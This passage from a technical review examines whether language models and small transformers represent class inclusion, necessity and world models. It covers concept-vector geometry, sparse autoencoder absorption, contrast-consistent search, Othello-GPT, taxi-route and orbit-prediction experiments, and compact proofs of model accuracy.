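Adding a good vector for "animal" to the hidden state should make all animal words more probable without favouring dogs over robins. If it did favour dogs, it would be partly a vector for mammals. Park and colleagues prove that a vector that meets this requirement perfectly has the same product with every animal word and, if the origin is chosen suitably, a product of zero with every other word. It follows that

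$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

so the vector for the broad concept is orthogonal, or at right angles, to the difference between the two vectors.

An invented example with two dimensions shows how this works. Let the animal vector be (2, 0) and the mammal vector (2, 2), so that the difference is (0, 2):

| Word | Its vector | Change in score after adding "animal" | Change in score after adding "mammal minus animal" |
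|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 2) | +4 | +4 |
| robin | (2, −2) | +4 | −4 |
| chair | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector makes "dog" and "robin" each about 55 times as probable relative to "chair" and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Adding the difference moves probability from "robin" to "dog". The mammal vector (2, 2) is the sum of the animal vector (2, 0) and the difference (0, 2), so it contains the animal vector exactly once, which is why the arrangement looks like class inclusion. Svozil (2026) points out in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* that concepts whose vectors are at right angles may still be logically related, because orthogonality only keeps a component along one direction from changing a reading along the other.

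Park and colleagues tested the claim on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of other concepts. They estimated a vector for each concept from 70% of its words. The remaining words had products with this vector near the expected value, while random words had products near zero.

They also added the difference between "animal" and "plant" to hidden states in Gemma. The odds of an animal word over a plant word rose by a factor of about 170 on average, while the average odds of a reptile word over a mammal word hardly changed. But the odds for individual reptile-mammal pairs typically shifted by a factor of about three in either direction. The test words were among those they had used to estimate the vectors. Because the change in a score is just a product of two vectors, the test doesn't measure how the rest of the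 network uses these vectors.

The right angles also depend on a choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues find them only after applying whitening, which rescales the space so that token vectors vary equally in every direction. Whitening doesn't affect the model's probabilities, because the hidden states are rescaled to compensate.

### Random vectors and controls

Two online posts, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the result is nearly automatic. Two random vectors with *d* dimensions are typically almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening pushes token vectors even closer to right angles. In the posts' experiments, the original code produced similar pictures for categories of unrelated objects and for untrained token vectors.

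However, two unrelated vectors don't satisfy the equation. If **a** and **b** have the same length and are at right angles to each other, then

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\, \mathbf{b} - \mathbf{a}) = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.71$$

which is far from zero. A reply from the original researchers, posted under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, makes this point with the critics' own word lists. The cosine between "sadness" and "joy" was 0.22, but the cosine between "sadness" and the difference of the two was 0.68. Park and colleagues later added a control in which they replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, and the cosines moved well away from zero.

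What does produce the right angle automatically is shared membership. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* uses six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose vectors are all at right angles. The tokens *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs", and *a* is a special kind of blegg called a "lant". The post adds up the members' vectors to get the vector for bleggs, and then the equation fails. But it holds if the vector is their average. With token vectors of length 1,

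$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - 3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{9} = 0$$

The category is meaningless, and the right angle appears only because *a* contributes to both vectors. Park and colleagues found the same effect when they randomly shuffled Gemma's token vectors among the words. The list of mammals was still part of the list of animals, and the right angles remained.

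They therefore estimated each concept's vector from its own random 70% of words, so that many of the words behind the mammal vector no longer contributed to the animal vector. With shuffled vectors, the cosines fell to around −0.2, close to the −0.24 expected for averages of random vectors when the narrow concept has half as many words as the broad one. With the real vectors, the cosines stayed near zero. Training had evidently given animal words something in common that could be detected from a sample of them. So the conference abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* goes too far in calling the results "trivially true", though the control doesn't show what the words have in common, or why.

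### Deriving the taxonomy from co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation that needs only counts of which words appear near each other. Let P_i be the probability of word *i*, and P_ij the probability that *i* and *j* appear within the same short stretch of text. Their measure of co-occurrence is

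$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

This is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they do so three times as often.

The central assumption is that M depends only on how many steps apart two words are in WordNet, and falls as the distance grows. Real text fits this on average, though individual pairs vary, and the theory treats the variation as noise. The fitted curve for one taxonomy is

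$$M_{ij} = f(\text{distance}), \qquad f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235 d}$$

In that seven-word taxonomy, organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. The curve gives about 0.57 for "plant" and "flower", which are one step apart, 0.17 for "flower" and "tree", and 0.01 for "flower" and "bird".

Word2vec is an older method that gives each word a single vector based on the words around it. Earlier work had shown that these vectors can be computed directly from M. With enough dimensions, and under some conditions on M, the dot product of the vectors for words i and j is M_ij. The distances in the taxonomy then determine all the angles between the word vectors.

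To describe the resulting shape, Nava and Wyart find the directions along which the word vectors vary most. These are the eigenvectors of M, and each has an eigenvalue that measures its strength. Working them out for the seven words with the fitted curve gives:

| Direction | Strength | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | All seven words | None |
| 2 | 2.71 | plant, flower, tree | animal, bird, fish |
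| 3 | 1.80 | flower | tree |
| 4 | 1.80 | bird | fish |

The other three directions are weaker and involve differences between levels of the taxonomy. The broadest division comes first, followed by the finer ones. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any taxonomy that branches regularly.

The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping all the plants with all the animals leaves the set of distances unchanged. Suppose a pattern gives each plant word a positive number and its animal counterpart the matching negative one. "Organism" is equally far from both groups, so their contributions to its value cancel, and multiplying the pattern by M produces another pattern of the same form. The same argument applies to flowers and trees within the plants. Because f falls with distance, words on the same side of a division reinforce each other more than words on the other side oppose them. The matrix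 for a smaller division forms one corner of the matrix for a larger one, so by Cauchy's interlacing theorem the strongest direction for the larger division is at least as strong as the one for the smaller.

For the test, Nava and Wyart computed word2vec vectors from co-occurrences in real text instead of training them. They used nouns that were single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and had only one sense among the words considered. From these they sampled taxonomies of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each word at the top, and compared the *k* strongest predicted directions with the *k* strongest actual ones:

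$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\, \lVert U_k^{\top} V_k \rVert^2$$

Here U contains the actual directions and V contains the predicted ones. The measure is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about k/15 if they are unrelated. The word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's token vectors (with or without whitening) matched the prediction much better than vectors with shuffled labels did.

Nava and Wyart also repeated the test by Park and colleagues, including the separate 70% samples, on vectors computed from the fitted curve alone. The cosines between parents and differences were again close to zero, but not exactly. These vectors involve no neural network or sentences, yet they pass the control that shuffled vectors fail. The distances build the taxonomy into the vectors, so the result depends on the finding that real co-occurrence follows WordNet.

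The theory doesn't cover how a language model is trained, so the match with Gemma was observed, not derived. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified form of next-token training, without hierarchies. In its model, "queen" has zero probability once the text establishes that a ruler is male. Training then separates the vectors for "king" and "queen" along the same direction as those for "man" and "woman". The effect would presumably be just as strong if a combination was missing from the data by accident as if it was impossible.

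### What the angles leave open

Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The vectors could still represent class inclusion, because whether a structure represents something depends more on its accuracy and use than on where it came from. For example, a historian could reconstruct an accurate family tree from which names appear together in old letters, then use it to work out who was whose cousin.

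Even so, the angles can't show that a model represents class inclusion, let alone represents it as necessary. For Park and colleagues, one concept falls under another if its list of words is part of the other's list. If the names of the town's 300 bachelors were all tokens, they would be part of both the list of unmarried people's names and the list of phone owners' names. If perfect vectors existed for these lists, the bachelor vector would contain both the unmarried vector and the phone-owner vector.

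Park and colleagues studied only the final layer and only concepts with single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to intermediate layers and longer names, with "Babe Ruth" and "baseball player" as an example. This makes the same difficulty more obvious, because Babe Ruth could have had a different career. If the same kind of structure covers him and baseball players as well as dogs and animals, it doesn't show that a relation is conceptually necessary.

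The structure may not be specific to kinds either. Words for surgical instruments often occur with words for other things found in hospitals. A useful control would test lists nested by topic, such as operating-theatre words within hospital words. If these produced equally good right angles, the angles would be as much evidence of shared topics as of class inclusion.

Steering alone doesn't show whether a model treats two concepts as necessarily connected or only correlated. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 directions in the middle layers of Llama models from pairs of opposites such as "beautiful" and "ugly" or "soft" and "hard". The angles between these directions closely matched the correlations in a survey of 1,750 Americans who had rated 360 words on the same scales. They then steered the hidden states for a word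 along one direction and asked the model about another. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, would probably make the model call it softer too. The side effects were roughly proportional to the cosine between the directions. Many beautiful things are hard, however, so a side effect like this can reflect association alone.

If a model encodes class inclusion, the relation should at least be asymmetric. Steering the model towards "dog" should make it predict that the thing described breathes and can die, as animals do, but steering it towards "animal" shouldn't make it predict that the thing barks. A single cosine similarity between the two concepts' vectors can't show this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

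### Implication between features

Features from a sparse autoencoder allow an asymmetric measure. A researcher can run a large collection of text through the model and count how often the "animal" feature is active when the "dog" feature is, and the reverse. Suppose "dog" is active on 200 tokens and "animal" on 5,000, including all of those 200:

$$P(\text{animal active} \mid \text{dog active}) = \frac{200}{200} = 1 \qquad\qquad P(\text{dog active} \mid \text{animal active}) = \frac{200}{5000} = 0.04$$

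This pattern is what one would expect if every dog is an animal and most animals aren't dogs, but it is still only a frequency. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that groups of features that tend to be active together also lie much closer together than in a random arrangement, so the features' positions don't provide independent confirmation.

The measure can also fail in the opposite way, and miss an implication that the model respects. The cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays silent because a more specific one has taken over its work. In the two-dimensional example, the hidden state for text about a dog might be (2, 2). A sparse autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

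| Active features | Sum | Number active |
|---|---|---|
| "animal" (2, 0) and "what is special about dogs" (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 2 |
| "dog" (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 1 |

Training penalises active features, so it favours the second way. The "animal" feature may then be active on cats, robins and trout but inactive on dogs, in which case the first probability above falls from 1 to 0. The hidden state still contains the whole animal vector, and a probe for animals would detect it.

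Chanin and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024), a study of spelling features. A feature for words beginning with S, for example, could fail to activate on "short" because a feature for that word had absorbed the information. Absorption reduces the number of active features most when the implication has no exceptions, because the combined feature is then never wrong. Such an implication is therefore especially likely to look as if it has exceptions. A coincidence without exceptions can be absorbed in the same way, so absorption isn't a sign of necessity.

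Which features are active is therefore an unreliable measure of implication. A better test is to rebuild the hidden state from the active features, apply a probe for animals, and check whether the probe's reading drops when the "dog" feature is removed. Park and colleagues suggest looking for different features. Their results imply that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap heavily and may be hard to separate, whereas those for "animal" and "mammal minus animal" would separate cleanly.

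Another remedy changes the training. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) arrange the features in nested groups, each of which has to rebuild the hidden state on its own. The smallest group has no room for a separate dog feature, so its "animal" feature has to be active on dogs. This greatly reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it, and it made the rebuilt states somewhat less accurate. Later in 2025, Chanin and others described feature hedging, in which an autoencoder with too few features mixes correlated properties into one. The small inner groups are prone to this, so although the method helps recover implications that absorption hides, it can also add correlations that aren't implications, such as an "animal" feature that picks up some of "farm" or "zoo".

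### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took a different approach. They looked for a direction that obeys a law of logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". A probe assigns probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two statements. Nobody tells the probe which answers are right. Training only minimises

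$$L = \big(p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\big)^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The first term enforces the law that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Before training, the researchers subtract the average "yes" state from the "yes" statements and the average "no" state from the "no" statements, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. On average across several models and sets of questions, the probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

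A probe for truth would obey the law, but so would many others. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can do equally well. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, the probe can set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Both terms are then zero. Take the property of mentioning a dog:

| Question | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Dog probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
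|---|---|---|
| Is every dog an animal? | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Is every dog a plant? | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Is every rose a plant? | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Is every rose an animal? | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both probes have a penalty of exactly zero, although the dog probe gets half the answers wrong.

The proof allows the probe to compute anything, but the method uses a linear probe, which can find only what the hidden states encode linearly. The proof therefore left open whether the problem would arise in practice. Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "banana" or "shed" to the end of each question, and the search often found a direction that tracked the added word instead of the answer. When they added the opinion of an invented person called Alice, the search could find her opinion instead.

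Adding more laws would exclude the direction for bananas but perhaps not the one for Alice's beliefs. One could require that "Tom is a bachelor and owns a phone" is never more probable than "Tom is a bachelor". The direction for Alice's beliefs would satisfy every such law if her beliefs were consistent. If a direction breaks a law, that is still evidence against its label, as it was for the truth probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested on negations.

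Contrast-consistent search trains a probe to give a statement and its negation scores that sum to 1, but a probe for necessity shouldn't follow this rule. It is neither necessary that Tom owns a phone nor necessary that he doesn't, so a perfect necessity probe would give both statements 0 and receive a penalty of 1. A search for necessity would have to use weaker rules, such as that whatever is necessary is true and that a claim and its negation are never both necessary. A probe that detected true sentences written in the style of a textbook would also satisfy both rules, so they wouldn't be enough to identify necessity.

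## Networks trained in worlds with known rules

A researcher looking for necessity in an ordinary language model first has to list some necessary relations, and the list may be wrong. This is less of a problem when the training data come from a game or a simulation, because the known rules provide an agreed list of what is permitted. In the board game Othello, nobody may play on an occupied square, and good players usually take a corner when they can. The data might contain very few exceptions to either pattern, but only the first is a rule. A researcher can apply Carnap's test of changing the distribution by generating games in which players ignore corners and checking which of the network's predictions change.

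The rules of these worlds differ in whether and how they are necessary. The rules of Othello are close to conceptual necessities, since people who dropped them would be playing a different game. The law of gravity is a natural necessity. Manhattan's street plan isn't necessary, because the city could have laid out its streets differently.

### Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote each game as a list of the squares played and trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square. The lists didn't include the board, the colours of the discs or the rules. The researchers generated about 20 million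 games by choosing legal moves at random, so the games contained no strategy to imitate.

After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorizing particular games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only about 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether each square was empty, black or white. Small non-linear probes were wrong about 2% of the time, but linear ones did much worse. Later researchers found that linear probes worked well if the labels were "current player's" and "opponent's" instead of "black" and "white". The hidden states had contained the information, but the earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels.

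To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers altered its hidden states until the probe read one disc as having changed colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and which therefore could not have appeared in the data. The network made about 0.1 wrong predictions per board, compared with more than 2.5 without the alteration. The link between a board and its legal moves inside the network therefore holds for at least some counterfactual boards.

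It's less clear whether the network treats an illegal move as impossible or only as very unusual. The training games contained no illegal moves, so either way it would have learned to give them very low probabilities.

### One rule or many

In Othello, one rule for trapping discs covers every square and direction. The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reported that the network instead uses many narrow rules, each about a few squares. For example, one rule might be that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the disc on B4 now belongs to that player. This is often but not always right, because it ignores who owns the disc at the far end of the line.

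Evans and colleagues required the Apperception Engine's rules to be strictly universal, which would exclude rules like this. A general rule is more reliable because someone who applies it correctly will be right about a line of discs they have never seen, whereas a collection of local rules may have no rule for that line, or two that conflict.

Local rules don't exclude an internal board, since the network could use them to work out what is on each square. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who all worked on the original experiment, accept both findings. Their 2025 paper, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describes Othello-GPT as having a world model that explains only part of its behaviour, alongside a variety of brittle heuristics.

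In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that the board these networks encode may also be incomplete. They took networks trained on a million games and trained them further to output the whole board. The networks often got some discs wrong, but the board they output frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true one. Researchers now largely agree that these networks encode something like a board, but disagree about how much of it they encode and how general the rules for updating it are.

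### A definition of having a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wanted a definition that researchers could test. Let w be a state of the world, here the position on the Othello board. A function α turns it into data, here the list of moves, and f₁ computes the network's hidden state from the data. The network contains a world model if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, recovers a simple description φ of the world from the hidden state:

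$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)$$

In practice the two sides need only be approximately equal. As this condition is too easy to meet, Li and colleagues add three more:

- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function gives the same description directly from the data.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function gives it from the output. A network trained to print the board obviously contains the board.
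- It is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it, so that changing it changes the output in a predictable way.

The requirement that a world model be learned excludes structure that is already easy to recover from the data. Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear picture of geography and social facts, so finding that picture in a language model doesn't show that the network computed anything interesting. The same doubt applies to the taxonomies that Nava and Wyart derived from co-occurrence. Likewise, "unmarried" might be easy to recover from the hidden state of a network given the town's records, but only because the records have a column for it.

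The definition covers the current state of the world but not the effects of actions, which are left for later work. It also doesn't distinguish rules from habits. Suppose a network infers from a man's shopping list whether he owns a phone, and uses that to predict what he buys next. The network could meet all the definition's conditions whether phones were compulsory or just popular.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

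Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, applied a stricter test to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained the transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, and nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the predictions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers crossing other roads.

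One of their tests compares different routes that end in the same place. Suppose one taxi reaches the corner of Fifth Avenue and 42nd Street from the north and another reaches it from the west, and both are going to the same hotel. If s and s′ are their routes so far, a network that encodes the street map should satisfy

$$\text{state}(s) = \text{state}(s') \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{next turns} \mid s) = P(\text{next turns} \mid s')$$

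A matching test uses routes that end at different corners, where the network should allow different turns if the streets do.

The street plan is contingent, but two taxis at the same corner are necessarily in the same place. A network that fails the first test may have encoded which turns tend to follow which, without a stable representation of the corner.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, repeated the experiment with six passes through the data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. They also tried two other ways of training. One predicts several future turns at once. The other, next-latent prediction, also trains the network so that its next hidden state can be predicted from the current one and the next turn. For the last column of the table, they replaced the network's choice with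 a random legal turn 75% of the time:

| Training | Next turn legal | Whole route legal | Same continuation from the same state | Route legal despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn only | 100% | 97.0% | 65% | 85% |
| Several turns at once | 100% | 98.1% | 64% | 95% |
| Next-latent prediction | 100% | 98.7% | 71% | 95% |
| The true map | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All the networks look perfect in the first column, so accuracy on the next turn is a poor test of whether a network has a map. Next-latent prediction helps, but 71% is still far from 100%. Both taxis can take legal turns and still continue differently, so the 65% doesn't mean that about a third of the implied map is wrong. The networks also handled detours well, which suggests their maps were useful despite the inconsistencies.

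Results for predicting several turns at once are mixed. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that this method made same-state predictions more consistent when the training data were shortest routes. Teoh and colleagues used routes with random turns and found no improvement. The difference might come from the data or from how each group measured consistency.

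### The inductive bias probe

A network may encode a state and still not use it when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at how networks extrapolate from a few examples, which depends on their inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern that a learner tends to prefer. Their inductive bias probe doesn't read hidden states. It has four steps:

1. Give every state of the world a random label, 0 or 1.
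2. Train a copy of the network on the labels of 100 examples.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new labels, 100 times in all.

If the network extrapolates from the state, two inputs that lead to the same state should receive the same prediction every time. Inputs that lead to different states should often receive different ones. With m for the trained copy and φ for the function from inputs to states, the two measures are

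$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \varphi(x) = \varphi(x')\big), \qquad \text{D-IB} = P\big(m(x) \neq m(x') \mid \varphi(x) \neq \varphi(x')\big)$$

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A network needs to do well on both, because a network that gave every input the same answer would do well on one of them, since it would never separate inputs with the same state.

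One test world is a line with five positions, and the training data are lists of steps to the left, steps to the right and pauses. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right" both end at position 2, so a network should make the same prediction after either list. Every network trained on these lists predicted legal steps 100% of the time, but the transformer scored 0.48 for treating lists that end at the same position alike and 0.68 for distinguishing lists that end at different positions. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a fixed-size memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

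All the networks were more likely to confuse two states if the same moves were legal in both. For example, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same steps, whereas position 1 doesn't allow a step left and position 5 doesn't allow a step right. A network doesn't need to distinguish positions 2 and 3 to predict a legal next step, though it does to predict some later ones. Networks were also more likely to confuse two Othello states if they had the same legal moves. Similarly, if "bachelor" and "widower" were mostly followed by the same words, a network could learn to predict text well while hardly distinguishing them.

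The scores for Othello are harder to interpret. The trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when Vafa and colleagues trained both to predict which player had more discs, the previously trained transformer got 95.6% right and the other got 75.4%. The first had evidently learned something useful about the board in its earlier training that the probe didn't detect.

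Vafa and colleagues claim that networks with a stronger inductive bias learned such tasks better, and they report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 without their signs. The correlations with accuracy, recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, are about the same size but negative, meaning that networks with higher scores did worse. Much of this is due to an untrained network with an extreme score, so it would be a mistake to conclude the opposite of what they claim. But the figures don't show that the probe predicts how well a network will learn a new task.

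### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

The best-known use of the probe concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that had learned only Kepler's result could predict orbits as well as one that had learned Newton's, but it could not predict how an apple falls.

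Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999). But when they trained copies of the transformer on simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, the copies extrapolated poorly and often made similar predictions for very different states.

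In a more direct test, the researchers gave the network 1% of the true force vectors for orbits in our solar system and trained it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, but a very simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same examples.

They also trained the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of other solar systems. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. Given five samples, it produced five nonsensical laws, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when given the simple method's predictions.

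The force vectors are better evidence than the strange formulas. If a planet is much lighter than its star, its orbit hardly depends on its own mass. A pebble in Earth's place would follow the same path, although the force on it would be far smaller. The transformer received only positions, which aren't enough to work out the size of the force. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data, but the simple method had the masses themselves. The force vectors avoid the problem because the researchers scaled them so that the largest in each orbit had length 1.

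Vafa and colleagues also conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples were drawn at random from a single network's predictions. Getting five formulas from them suggests that no short formula fitted the predictions well, and isn't evidence that the network contained five laws.

### Changes to training that recover a force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer failed because of how it was trained. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so at the start of training the vectors for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than any other two. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely would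 have trouble computing a distance, let alone a force.

Liu and colleagues made three changes in a simpler simulation. They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise to past positions during training so that it learned to correct small errors, and limited how many past positions it could use. Newton's laws need only the last two positions, provided the force at each point is fixed. Linear probes then found different things depending on the limit:

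| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given many past positions seems to fit an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, while one given only two computes something like Newton's force. The first network predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training only for accurate predictions would therefore favour fitting ellipses over computing forces.

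The probe result is less impressive than an R² of 0.999 sounds. If a planet's successive positions are 0, 1 and 1.9, it would have reached 2 without any force, so the missing 0.1 shows the force. In general, with time steps of length Δt and a force per unit of mass a,

$$a_t \approx \frac{r_{t+1} - 2r_t + r_{t-1}}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

The right-hand side is a linear combination of the two input positions and the correct output. Any network that predicts well from two positions will therefore contain the components of the force in nearly this form, whether or not it computes a force to make its predictions. Such a world model would hardly be emergent under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition. The argument doesn't cover the overall size of the force, which isn't a linear function of the positions.

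Liu and colleagues also used the same central mass for every orbit in their simulation. In the original data, the star's mass varied, so a network would need at least three positions to estimate how strongly the star pulls and predict the next position. Liu and colleagues expect a network with Newton's law to do better in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the tokens and varied the masses. In their most successful version for learning forces, the network learns to predict both a planet's movement relative to its star and how its own hidden state changes as the planet moves. After further training on 25 known forces per orbit, the average cosine between the directions of the predicted and true forces was 0.34 for the standard network and 0.54 for this version. When they doubled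 the star's mass without further training, the averages were 0.27 and 0.41.

This is a real improvement, but a cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, and gravity always points straight at the star. The result also comes from a single training run of each network. A network's predictions of a planet's position can also become more accurate while following the laws of motion less closely. In another comparison, a version that took the geometry of the bodies into account reduced the average squared error in position from 0.20 to 0.06, but the predicted planets' angular momentum, which should stay constant, drifted more than before.

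Larger networks trained on many physical systems have a similar problem. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five architectures in 25 settings and found that neither more complex data nor greater model size reliably made the models robust outside the training distribution. None of these studies proves that a transformer can't learn Newton's law. The preference for simple solutions in the theorem by Zhang and colleagues would help a transformer learn it, but ordinary training on orbits doesn't seem to make that preference strong enough.

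### Why a domino stays standing

Even a perfect simulation might leave out why something must happen. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Someone builds a computer out of dominoes that stand up again after they fall. To test whether a number is prime, the operator places that many dominoes in a row at the start and tips the first. Dominoes fall along one path if the machine finds a divisor and along another if it finds none.

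Suppose the operator enters 641, and a visitor asks why a certain domino on the divisor path never falls. A good answer is that 641 is prime. If it had a divisor other than 1 and itself, at least one of the nine primes up to 25 would divide it, and none does. The same reason would apply to a machine made of steel, or to one that tried the divisors in a different order. Someone who tracks the dominoes could also answer that the domino's neighbour never fell, nor did the neighbour's neighbour, which is true but unhelpful.

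Suppose someone has glued down the last domino on the divisor path of a second machine. For 641, both machines go through exactly the same states, so the record of that run doesn't show which machine produced it. But the free domino would have fallen for 642, while the glued one couldn't have fallen for any number.

Gupta and Pruthi consider the reply that a world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. They answer that if researchers can add any abstract state they like, no failure could count against the framework. This seems too strong, because once a researcher specifies which abstract state a network should contain, the claim is as testable as the one about the Othello board. A probe could look for primality in the hidden states while the network processes the dominoes for a new number. If changing that state from "prime" to "not prime" made the network predict that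 the divisor path would fall, the claim would have passed a serious test.

The domino example shows that neither tracking the dominoes nor having a label for what they compute is enough to understand the machine. A network could contain a feature that means "prime" simply because certain numbers always go with certain paths, and still lack the reason they go together, which is a fact about division.

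### Proofs about every input

Testing a network on examples does not show how it behaves on other inputs, but for a small enough network, a mathematical proof can. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Each bound covers all possible inputs, including any missing from the training data.

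Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. A computer can check every one, and that is already a proof. But the number of checks grows very quickly with longer inputs. Ten numbers give about 10¹⁸ inputs, and a language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. A compact proof uses an explanation of how the network works to cover many inputs with one calculation.

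These networks have a single layer, and it does roughly two things. It pays more attention to larger numbers, and it raises the score of whichever numbers it attends to. An idealised version with invented figures shows how a proof can use this. Suppose that the attention on a number t is proportional to exp(2t), that the attention on all four numbers adds up to 1, and that each number adds 10 times its attention to its own score and nothing to any other. If the largest number is m, the other three are at worst all m − 1, so

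$$\text{attention on } m \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-2}} \approx 0.71$$

The score for m is therefore at least 7.1, and higher if m appears more than once. No other number can score more than 2.9. This short calculation proves that the idealised network is right on all 16.8 million inputs.

In a real network, each number also slightly changes the scores of the others. If these disturbances are never larger than 1, the lowest possible score for m is 6.1 and the highest for any other number is 3.9, so the proof still works. If they can be as large as 3, the limits become 4.1 and 5.9, so the proof fails. The network may still be right every time, because the disturbances may mostly cancel out, but showing that they do would require examining them in detail, which makes the proof longer.

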